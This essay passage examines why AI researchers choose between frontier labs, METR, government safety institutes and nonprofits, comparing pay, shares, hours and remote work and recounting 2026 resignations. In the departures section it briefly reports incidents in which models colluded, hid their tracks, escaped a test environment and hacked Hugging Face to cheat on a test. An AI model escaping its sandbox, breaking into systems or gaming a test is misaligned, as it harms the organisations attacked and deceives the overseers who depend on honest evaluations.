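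A stock market listing can also make it easier to leave. Before the listing, an employee may be rich on paper but unable to buy a house. Many start-ups also give employees only about 90 days after resigning to exercise vested options, so those who leave must find the money to buy shares they can't yet sell, and often to pay tax on them. Employees who expect a listing therefore have a good reason to stay until it happens. Parekh (2026), in the financial newsletter *AI*, puts OpenAI's listing in 2027, so its staff have that reason now.

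After a listing, employees can sell their shares gradually. Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that another 35 percent becomes eligible for sale after the company publishes its 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could have sold $1 million of them in November and can sell another $3.5 million in the new year, if the price holds. More shares become available about every two weeks after each later set of results, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

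These limits on selling, known as a lock-up, differ from vesting because they apply to shares the employee already owns, so she doesn't need to stay at the company to benefit when the lock-up ends. A lock-up could still delay a career change if she wants cash in the bank before she takes a pay cut. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave. Two weeks later, with most of the shares still locked up, it is too early to tell whether they will.

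Shares are also riskier than salary. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and had fallen by a fifth by the following evening. To someone with a mortgage and no savings, $600,000 in shares is worth less than $600,000 in salary. Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers put money ahead of the mission. The company probably asks candidates this because it thinks they care about the shares.

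### METR's high salaries and unfilled jobs

Salary does not seem to be all that keeps researchers out of safety nonprofits. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, says it has trouble hiring. Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that the main limit on AI safety research is people, not money. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000. Barnes said she would like a team many times larger and that METR could raise the money for it.

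METR was also advertising high salaries by 2024, with a range of $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers and up to $555,000 for another technical role. Two years later it was still short of people. This is fairly good evidence that a salary of around half a million dollars is not enough by itself to fill these jobs.

It is much weaker evidence that the missing researchers don't care about pay. Chris Painter, METR's president, said in the same interview that its pay is close to the companies' but comes without stock. Even METR's top advertised salary is about half of what Epoch AI estimates an ordinary lab researcher earns in total. METR has closed the smaller part of the gap, and researchers who turn it down may be doing so because of the rest.

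METR also rejects applicants. METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years of professional cloud computing experience, at a salary of $285,548 to $428,581. Applicants to METR may have to pass a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial of about two days in the office. Barnes may therefore mean that many people want to work at METR but too few are good enough. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people, and that the shortage already limits which questions METR can study, especially about how models reason internally. If the field is that short of skilled people, higher pay at METR would mostly move them from one safety organisation to another.

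It would be hard to pay newcomers more than the colleagues they work beside, which is one reason an employer with money to spare doesn't just raise its offers until enough good people accept. If METR paid all 35 of its staff $400,000 and needed to offer $600,000 to attract one more, paying everyone the same would cost $7 million in raises on top of the new researcher's salary. METR is open to paying exceptional researchers above the range, which helps, but only as long as the exceptions are few.

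When a team grows fast, its senior researchers do less research because they have to interview and supervise newcomers. A team of 35 that doubled in a year would spend a good part of that year training its new members, however much it paid.

Painter expects that more company staff would join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, even if they weren't offered stock. A bill under discussion in Washington would require developers of large models to undergo outside safety audits, and METR could become one of the auditors. If Painter is right, some researchers stay at the labs because they doubt that an outside evaluator has much influence, and a law could attract them to METR without higher salaries. He has an interest in saying so, but he is also one of the few people who hear why candidates refuse.

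METR could largely answer this question from its own hiring records. If it makes few offers and nearly all are accepted, the shortage is of skilled candidates. If it makes many offers and loses candidates to labs, the shares those labs offer are the most likely reason. But if the best candidates never apply, METR would need to ask people who have never considered working there.

### Three offers in the Bay Area

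A hypothetical researcher with three job offers in the San Francisco Bay Area illustrates how much the other features of a job would have to be worth. Because all three jobs are in the same region, the benefits of living there don't affect the comparison.

Suppose a researcher has three offers. METR offers her about $394,000, the middle of its usual range. The US government offers $195,200, the most its ordinary pay scales allowed in 2025, for a post at CAISI's San Francisco office. A frontier lab offers total compensation of $1 million, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top labs, so this example assumes that the lab's salary is also $394,000 and the other $606,000 is in shares, which are taxed like salary when they vest.

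The table uses federal and California tax rates for 2025, with standard deductions and payroll taxes but no pension contributions. Rent is $4,000 a month in each case.

| | Frontier lab | METR | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $394,000 | $394,000 | $195,200 |
| Shares vesting each year | $606,000 | – | – |
| Left after tax | $531,000 | $236,000 | $131,000 |
| Left after tax and rent | $483,000 | $188,000 | $83,000 |
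| Yearly value the job's other features must add | – | $295,000 | $400,000 |

METR pays $606,000 a year less than the lab before tax, but $295,000 less after tax. To choose METR, she must value its purpose, independence and other features at $295,000 a year more than the lab's. For the government job at CAISI, the figure is $400,000. If she has already ruled out the lab, METR pays $105,000 a year more than CAISI after tax.

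Working at METR would cut what she has left after rent by 61 percent, and working for the government would cut it by 83 percent. Those are large cuts for someone with no savings. Even if METR offered her the top of its pay range, she would need to value the job's other features at about $240,000 a year to choose it.

The result depends heavily on the share price. If the lab's shares fell by half before they vested, METR's other features would need to be worth only about $151,000 a year. If the shares doubled, the figure would rise to about $575,000. If they became worthless, she would earn the same in either job. A researcher who thinks AI companies are overvalued would therefore value the same offer much less than one who expects them to take over much of the economy.

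Savings also make the pay cut proportionally smaller. Suppose she has already worked at a lab and has $10 million after selling her shares and paying the tax, which brings in $300,000 a year after tax. Choosing METR over the lab then reduces what she has to spend after rent by 38 percent, and choosing the government job reduces it by 51 percent. The differences in dollars are the same as without savings, but at METR she would have $488,000 a year after rent, slightly more than a newcomer with no savings would have at the lab.

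For some people who are not US citizens, visa sponsorship could make up for much of the gap. METR says it can probably sponsor an infrastructure engineer from abroad for an H-1B visa without the lottery that companies face. An engineer who would otherwise have to leave the country might value that more than the shares.

A researcher who cares mainly about reducing the risks of AI could take the lab's offer and give the extra $295,000 a year to safety organisations. METR would have to refuse her donation, because it takes no funding from frontier AI companies or their staff. If Barnes is right that METR needs people more than money, a researcher who could pass its tests would help it more by joining, even if it could accept the money.

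## Hours, stress, family and remote work

The researcher with three offers would give up $295,000 a year after tax by choosing METR over the lab. If the lab expects her to work most evenings and weekends, part of that money pays for the extra hours. But nobody seems to have measured working hours at frontier labs, safety nonprofits and government institutes in a way that allows a fair comparison.

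### Hours and office rules

Most public information about hours concerns the labs and comes from journalists. In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported on a memo in which Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was best for productivity and recommended coming to the office every weekday. That June, *Wired* reported that many people at OpenAI were working 80 hours a week and that the company was about to shut down for most of a week to let them rest. Neither figure is an average, since Brin was giving advice and *Wired* relied on employees who may have had their busiest colleagues in mind.

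There is even less evidence about METR. It serves dinner at the office, which suggests that some people are still there in the evening.

Office rules are easier to compare because employers put them in job adverts. In 2025 Anthropic asked staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time, with more for some roles, and OpenAI asked for three days a week. METR has advertised on-site jobs. The British government expects most civil servants to spend 60 percent of their time in the office, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to bring staff back to the office full-time. Under these stated policies, the labs were at least as flexible as the public-interest employers.

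Leave doesn't clearly favour either side. METR offers unlimited leave, and Anthropic has advertised generous vacation and flexible hours. A new US federal employee gets 13 days a year, while a new British civil servant gets 25. The 25 days may be worth more than they look, because people usually take a fixed allowance but may hesitate to ask for time off when leave is unlimited.

### Strain at AISI and the labs

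In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several AISI employees had taken mental health leave or received professional counselling, according to a summary in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. Four people familiar with the situation pointed to intense testing before each new generation of models came out, and to how fast the technology was spreading and improving.

Four people's accounts can show that some of their colleagues are struggling, but not how many, or whether the problem is worse than at other demanding employers. The *Financial Times* also reported stress and burnout at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A researcher at a lab therefore can't infer from the article that a safety job would be easier on her. At AISI, she might still have to work toward the labs' launch dates, because the labs decide when there is a new model to test.

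The closest thing to a staff survey covers people who work on AI risk, animal welfare and other causes popular with effective altruists. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, described the results on an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. Among respondents, 68 percent had trouble switching off from work, 59 percent had experienced some burnout, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 52 percent said that psychological difficulties had at least moderately hurt their productivity.

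With about 80 replies, the 45 percent figure has a margin of sampling error of roughly 11 percentage points. It could also be biased in either direction, because people who are struggling have more reason to answer a survey about it, but those who struggled most may already have left. Without the same survey of capabilities researchers, it's unclear whether safety work is harder on people than capabilities work.

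These rates may not be unusual for ambitious young researchers. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51 percent had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. The question was different, but the comparison suggests that insecure contracts and competition could account for much of the strain in AI safety, where many people also rely on a succession of short fellowships or grants.

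The other explanation is that the subject wears people down. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a summer at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations. One newcomer there burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The newcomer already had trouble separating work from private life, and people in the Bay Area often talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even without very long hours because the moral stakes make it hard to stop.

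This is one observer's account, but the cause of stress matters when choosing an employer. If the cause is worry about AI, a safety researcher who moves from Anthropic to METR will still be worried, so the stress isn't a reason to prefer either job. Changing employer could help a lot if the cause is long hours or bad managers.

### Putting a price on a working day

Wage records are a poor guide to how much pay people would give up for better working conditions. Americans with a formal arrangement to work from home earn about 10 percent more than similar people without one, which, taken literally, would mean employers have to pay people extra to work from home. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) instead used an experiment to measure what people would give up.

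Mas and Pallais advertised in 68 American metropolitan areas for telephone interviewers at a real call centre. Partway through the application, about 7,000 applicants each read two job descriptions and said which job they would take if both were available. In the main comparisons, one job was an ordinary 40-hour week in a downtown office, Monday to Friday from nine to five. The second job differed in some way, such as letting people work from home. The better-paid job offered $16 or $19 an hour, and the worse-paid job offered up to $5 less. Mas and Pallais decided at random which job paid less, and by how much.

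An applicant chooses to work from home if it is worth more to her than the pay she loses. The share of applicants who choose it when it pays $1 an hour less is therefore the share who value it at more than $1 an hour. Repeating this for each pay gap shows how that value varies among applicants.

Some applicants weren't reading closely. About 14.5 percent picked the clearly worse job even when it paid $5 less. People who choose at random pick the worse job only half the time, so somewhat more than a quarter of applicants must have been choosing at random. If α is the share who picked the worse job by accident and Y is the share who chose home working at a given pay gap, the share of attentive applicants who wanted it is

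P = (Y − α) / (1 − 2α)

For example, if 60 percent chose home working at a given pay gap, the corrected figure would be about 64 percent. The correction hardly changes the average v, but it changes the estimates for the most and least enthusiastic applicants considerably.

| Condition | Average value, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Setting one's own schedule | 2.8% |
| Option to work from home | 8% |
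| Avoiding evening work | 14% |
| Avoiding weekend work | 19% |
| Avoiding hours that the employer sets a week ahead | 20% |

Applicants disliked the last arrangement because it could include evenings and weekends, not because the hours were unpredictable. They wanted the same 20 percent when the hours were just as awkward but fixed from week to week. Preferences also varied widely between people. A quarter of applicants would have given up at least 14 percent of their pay to work from home, while about a fifth preferred the office even at equal pay.

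Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?* cautions that applicants for one call-centre job may not represent the whole workforce. Mas and Pallais tested this with a nationally representative survey, in which people valued working from home at 10 percent of pay and avoiding hours set by the employer at 29 percent. These values were similar to or higher than those of the job applicants. Mas and Pallais also found no detectable link between applicants' choices and their education or scores on a short cognitive test.

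AI researchers may still differ because of their work. A researcher who works on Sunday may be finishing an experiment that she chose and will get credit for, whereas a telephone interviewer makes the same calls as on Monday. Researchers also rate colleagues among the best things about a job, so they lose more by working from home. On the other hand, they earn enough to pay for comfort, and many can work from anywhere with a good internet connection.

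### What longer hours would cost

Mas and Pallais also offered some applicants a choice between 40 and 50 hours a week, with a base wage of $16 an hour and extra pay for the last ten hours. The answers imply that applicants valued their time during those ten hours at more than $20 an hour on average, or 1.25 times the base wage.

That ratio gives a rough test of the lab's offer. If the researcher worked 40 hours a week at METR, 48 weeks a year, she would earn about $123 an hour after tax. If she worked 80 hours a week at the lab, she would earn $295,000 more for 1,920 more hours. That is about $154 for each extra hour, or 1.25 times her hourly pay at METR. If she values her spare time as the call-centre applicants did, she should be close to indifferent but lean toward METR, since the 80th hour of work is surely worse than the 50th. But if the lab's week is 60 hours, she would earn about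 $307 for each extra hour, and the lab's offer is clearly better by this test.

So hours could decide whether a researcher chooses METR or a lab, but only if the gap is very large. Nobody knows whether METR's researchers work only 40 hours a week, and they could easily work far more if the mission makes it hard to stop. Many people at labs also enjoy the work and wouldn't see every extra hour as a drawback.

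### Technology workers and remote offers

Newer evidence on working from home comes from workers much more like AI researchers. In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) studied 1,396 American technology workers recruited through Levels.fyi between May 2023 and December 2024. The workers were 32 years old on average, and the jobs on offer paid an average of $239,000 a year in total compensation. Each worker reported at least two real job options, such as an outside offer and their current job, and said which one they had taken or were most likely to take.

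Cullen and colleagues model the appeal of a job as

V = 1.239 × ln(w) + 0.367 × r

Here w is total compensation, and r is 1 if the job is partly or fully remote and 0 if it is fully in person. A partly or fully remote job that pays w′ is as appealing as an in-person job that pays w when w′/w = exp(−0.367/1.239), or about 0.74. The average worker would therefore give up about 26 percent of total compensation to avoid a fully in-person job.

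The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 10.5 to 40.7 percent. It may also be too high if companies that allow remote work are better employers in ways the data don't record. Adding controls for employee ratings, benefits, location and the most common employers hardly changed the estimate, which is reassuring. The estimate is about the same in a published version by Cullen and colleagues, which covers more than 3,000 workers.

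Partly remote jobs were worth nearly as much to these workers as fully remote ones, which favours the labs if they still allow a few days a week at home. The average worker in this sample would find a hybrid job at $293,000 about as attractive as METR's $394,000 for on-site work. If METR let everyone work from home, a $1 million offer from a lab that required five days in the office would still be worth as much as $744,000 at METR, far more than METR pays.

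Technology workers also don't usually have to accept lower pay to work from home. Cullen and colleagues compared remote and in-person staff within 4,352 groups of people with the same employer, job title, location and experience, and found that remote staff earned 1.1 percent more. A researcher who wants to work from home two days a week can therefore often do so at a company that pays well, without moving to a nonprofit.

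### Parents, couples and people with family abroad

The clearest evidence on family comes from Mas and Pallais, who found that women, especially those with young children, valued working from home and avoiding irregular hours more than men did. It is reasonable to expect the same among AI researchers, and fathers who do much of the childcare may share these preferences, but nobody has tested either possibility.

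Parents could find a lab with 80-hour weeks unattractive at almost any salary. They wouldn't necessarily choose safety work instead, since many ordinary technology companies pay well and let people go home at six. Public-interest roles in the United States don't clearly offer better parental leave either. In 2025, OpenAI advertised up to 24 weeks of paid leave for parents who give birth, while federal employees get 12.

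Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, said that some people in the field also consider delaying or skipping parenthood because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon can feel this pressure, whether they work at OpenAI or METR.

For couples with two careers, a job in another city can cost a second income. In the formula, m includes a partner's earnings, and these may differ between the two jobs. What the household loses when the researcher takes job B becomes

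u(m(A) + w(A)) − u(m(B) + w(B))

A partner's salary makes a pay cut easier to bear, but only if the researcher can take the cut without moving. Suppose a researcher's partner earns $120,000 after tax in San Francisco, in a job that can't move. Compared with the lab job, taking the US government job would cost the couple $400,000 a year in San Francisco, or about $520,000 a year in Washington until the partner found work there.

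The evidence that this happens in AI safety is thin. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* mentions moves that don't work for a partner among the reasons people end up unhappy in the field. It also argues that mid-career people have more to give up, such as the life their spouse and children have in a city they like, and that they need both a belief that AI is dangerous and a suitable job to move to. Both points are plausible, but the essay gives no numbers. CSET's survey does suggest that such ties matter to many US citizens.

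For researchers with parents abroad, leave may matter more than daily hours. A new US federal employee, with 13 days of leave a year, could visit parents in Seoul once for about two weeks, while METR's unlimited leave might allow a second trip. Working from Seoul for a month would help even more, but visa rules, tax or the security of unreleased models could rule that out, whether the researcher works at a lab or at an institute that tests the lab's models. No survey has asked AI researchers how much pay they would give up for longer visits home.

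## Reasons researchers give for joining, refusing and leaving

Pay records and surveys can't show why a particular person turned down a particular job, but in the autumn of 2026 several AI researchers publicly explained why they had left a frontier lab. Two of them went to METR, which pays high salaries but has no shares to offer.

### Three departures in September 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He also objects that outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He doubts that governments will have the will to restrain a technology they can't observe. He hopes to show at METR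 that independent checks are possible.

Josh Engels, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before choosing METR, according to Yicai's *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Engels said he was increasingly convinced that people do not have AI under control. He has long put the chance of losing control above 20 percent, and he cited recent incidents in which models colluded, broke into companies and hid their tracks. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported his move and Benton's on 11 September.

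Jacob Coxon did capabilities work, spending about three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September with no new job arranged. In an interview with *TIME*, also published by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because progress was speeding up and was not under control. He pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

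None of the three named pay, location or working hours as a reason in these accounts. But Engels refused offers from labs, and if those offers resembled those of the hypothetical researcher in the Bay Area, METR's other features must have been worth at least $295,000 a year to him. Benton could presumably have stayed at Anthropic, so the same reasoning applies to him. Both were already safety researchers who feared a catastrophe within a few years, so their choices are a poor guide to what METR would have to pay someone less worried.

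Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. If he had a $2.4 million grant vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have brought him $300,000. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for acting on his beliefs at his own expense, and argued that giving up the shares protects him from the charge that he stands to profit.

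Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and someone with a large holding there could give up $300,000 more easily than a new graduate could. The loss also made his warning more credible, which he may have thought worth the money. Because he left Anthropic without a new job, his choice shows how much he wanted to stop working there, but not how he would rank METR against a government institute.

### Advertising, weapons and constant deadlines

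Other researchers have resigned over different principles. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after Google signed a military contract. DeepMind and some of its leaders had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the honest options for those who made the pledge are to explain themselves, renounce it or quit. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the same week. He wrote that he had seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not name a specific cause.

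*New York Magazine* interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026) summarises the interviews in Chinese and concludes that these people had always known about the dangers of AI, and that some had joined because of those dangers. They later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Coxon, for example, decided to leave after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the next year's plans. He learned that some people at the company no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time.

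A researcher's opinion of her employer can change while her pay and tastes stay the same. If she stops trusting the lab's leaders, she values its amenities less, which lowers a(A) in the formula for choosing between two jobs. A safety organisation could then hire her at a salary she would have refused a year earlier.

David Robinson comes closest to citing working conditions as a reason for leaving. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 frontier model releases. In *The Atlantic*, according to Huxiu, he described a company that rushed from one release to the next without giving him and his colleagues time to consider fundamental changes. He presented this as a danger to the public and compared the care he thinks AI needs to the care needed to run a nuclear power station. The same schedule would wear many people out, but exhaustion is a less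 impressive reason to give for resigning.

### Moves to labs and between labs

Two of the most prominent moves of 2026 were between labs. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). In the same week, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. The Executive Brief's *John Jumper exits Google DeepMind for Anthropic* says he planned to take time to recharge first.

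Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, writes that the moves raise doubts about whether Google can stay at the forefront. In August, five current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune (2026) that the wider run of departures was due to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer before their stock market listings, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and poor morale.

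Shares alone can't easily explain Shazeer's move. He was presumably rich already and may have cared more about working for the lab he thought was ahead, though that is a guess about one man. Neither move involved a public-interest employer, so they are better evidence of why researchers choose one lab over another than of why they choose or refuse public-interest work.

Safety researchers have changed labs for reasons much like the top answers in CSET's survey, such as colleagues and the freedom to pursue their own research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that he wanted to return to hands-on technical work alongside people deeply engaged with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

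Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised a fifth of its total to the problem the team worked on. TIME reported that he went to Anthropic. The shortage thus led him to move to another lab that had plenty of computing power, which a nonprofit could hardly have offered him.

Freedom to publish has had a similar effect. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, describes Google Brain in 2018 as a dream job for research in an open environment. Seven years later, after Google had merged Brain into DeepMind, he left for Anthropic, initially for a year, to continue his work on attacks against machine-learning systems. Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's difficulties with publishing. Carlini sought this freedom at another company, although it is usually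 considered an advantage of universities.

Other people have given up public-interest roles to join a lab. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems will seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says his new job is to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. No nonprofit could have offered him that job, because Anthropic decides how Claude behaves.

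A METR researcher who later moved to OpenAI gave a similar reason. He wanted to tell the world whether AI systems are close to recursive self-improvement, in which they build better successors, and thought he could study this better from inside OpenAI. He would have turned down lab offers for many other roles. He and Benton both wanted to inform the public about what labs are doing, but they moved in opposite directions. They seem to have disagreed about where a researcher can learn the most and whether the public should have to rely on a company's own staff for this information.

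Some researchers join labs for more ordinary career reasons. Yao (2025) writes in *My infant year as an AI researcher* that he left a physics postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic mostly because he wanted a field with more chances for young people. He moved to Google DeepMind in September 2025. Someone at his career stage might well turn down a safety nonprofit for the same reason if its only two senior posts were taken.

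Researchers can also change their work without changing employers. Irpan (2024) switched from robotics to safety inside Google DeepMind. Besides his views on AI, he listed what he called "boring personal reasons". After eight years he had been on the robotics team longer than his own manager, and he felt he needed a change. A colleague who wanted to do safety work at METR would have had to change employers and perhaps move to a new city. Irpan had to do neither, so some people who want to do safety work probably do it at a lab because that takes the least upheaval.

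### Staying at a university, and leaving a government

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas chose not to join an AI lab. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they worry that AI expertise is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Lab staff use models months ahead of the public's. Chandar and Frazier write that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Many of their friends and colleagues have left universities. They argue that if professors and students keep leaving, society risks losing the people who understand AI well enough to govern it.

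Chandar and Frazier's argument applies even to careful companies, which should have critics who understand their products and don't depend on them for pay. But the labs' head start makes it harder for outsiders to be well-informed critics. A professor who stays outside keeps her independence but may be judging outdated models, and each colleague who leaves makes her university a little less attractive to the next one. Scholars in economics, law and policy, the fields Chandar and Frazier write about, can do a great deal without access to an unreleased model, but a machine-learning professor would give up more by staying.

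Geoffrey Irving's case shows most clearly that family and location can affect where researchers work. He left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls the job his favourite to date, but says he is leaving for family reasons to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He plans to start a nonprofit for alignment research rather than return to a lab, and will continue to advise AISI.

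Location therefore decided which city Irving would work in, but not whether he would work in the public interest. AISI still lost its chief scientist. A record of job moves would show only that he left government for a nonprofit. Someone reading it might blame civil service pay or bureaucracy, although Irving says that government friction at AISI has eased in many ways.

### Protesting from inside

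Far more researchers have objected in public without resigning. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 lab employees signed a letter, "Pacing the frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and a few of Anthropic's co-founders, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026). No chief executive signed, but OpenAI shared the letter on X.

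Executives also signed the letter, so signing can't have been a great risk to anyone's career. The letter is better evidence that concern is widespread than that staff were defying their employers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, was bolder when Coxon resigned. He wrote that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade as above 10 percent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counts him among three Anthropic researchers who went public that night. Hubinger added that he believes Anthropic is trying its best, and he kept his job.

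Coxon told *TIME* that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues and found broad agreement about the risks. In his view, they stayed because they had fatalistically accepted that the race would go on and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. His colleagues might instead say that they disagreed with him about what one person's resignation can achieve.

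According to Huxiu, he also said that staying at a lab is a way to cope with feeling powerless, because people there can at least watch the next model being trained. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, recalled a researcher telling him that he was now nobody and asking who would protect him. None of the surveys asked about the benefit of being close to the centre of events, which a nonprofit would find hard to match.

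### The argument for leaving

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers he had trained or influenced. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. He thinks their chief executives are too constrained by shareholders, profit and each other to stop, and that regulation will probably not come in time. He adds that organisations outside the companies have money and plans but not enough people.

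Bengio founded one of those organisations, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting as well as giving moral advice, but he also draws on his own experience. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

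The best reply to his first claim is that a researcher deciding where to work controls only her own contribution to a lab's safety effort. Even if that effort is far too small, she could still do more good by adding to it than by joining LawZero. Many people also worry about who would replace them. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped between leaving their work to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm.

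Some simple algebra helps to show when that worry should count. Let I be the harm that her safety work at the lab prevents each year, R the harm that her replacement there would prevent, and O the harm she would prevent at an outside organisation whose post would otherwise stay empty. Leaving then does more good if

O > I − R

If the lab can easily find someone just as good, I − R is close to zero and almost any useful job outside the lab is an improvement. A safety researcher should therefore be more willing to leave if she is easy to replace, and has more reason to stay if she is brilliant and unusually careful.

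The reasoning reverses for capabilities work. Little changes when an easily replaced engineer resigns, because someone else trains the model, but a top researcher's departure could slow her lab down because few people can do her work. If she joins a rival lab, though, her work there may offset the slowdown. The argument therefore supports leaving the frontier labs altogether, which Bengio recommends but Shazeer and Jumper did not do.

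Resigning can also attract public attention. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios. A researcher who had never worked at a lab would not have drawn that kind of attention, though such resignations will surely draw less as they become more common.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay on an online forum, goes further than Bengio and argues that safety researchers at labs make things worse, because a reputation for taking safety seriously helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell its products. It also argues that managers can assign a safety researcher to work she never agreed to do, and that long hours among colleagues on the same pay can distort her judgement.

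This argument is strongest where the safety research is mostly for show. A commenter replying to a related forum question, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, argues that it would not obviously be better, and that it is good for some safety researchers to know what is going on at the top labs. The two sides could agree to settle the matter by checking whether a lab has ever, to its own disadvantage, delayed or changed a model because of what its safety team found. Usually only insiders know this, so it is hard for people deciding whether to join a lab to find out.

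### The argument for staying

The case for staying at a lab is that staff have vastly more information and resources for doing good than outsiders do, which even Bengio concedes.

Irving used to find this argument persuasive. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside a company, because of its scale and access to frontier models. He now writes that "this was a bad take!" Some research does go most smoothly inside a lab, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks people at labs tend to mistake this work for all the research that matters, partly through groupthink, and so explore a narrow range of strategies.

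Irving has worked both inside and outside the labs, so he can compare them better than most people can, but he is about to start an outside organisation and has reason to favour such organisations. His argument implies that the right employer depends on the project. Someone who wants to test a training method on the largest models should probably join a lab, while someone working on mathematical guarantees may lose little by working elsewhere.

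The other part of the case is that researchers can influence their employer. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

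Staff pressure may not have been the main cause. Executives were also responding to a political backlash against AI, and OpenAI says its positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. The day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi reads the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent.

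Others tried to change their companies from within and failed. Turner says he pressed Google for months and that the company left his proposal to "wilt unattended" until it signed its military deal. Kokotajlo says OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. He calls the reasoning he heard at the labs a kind of moral debt. A company builds up power now, by means it admits are dangerous, and promises to use that power for good later, but it doesn't have to keep the promise while a competitor is still in the race.

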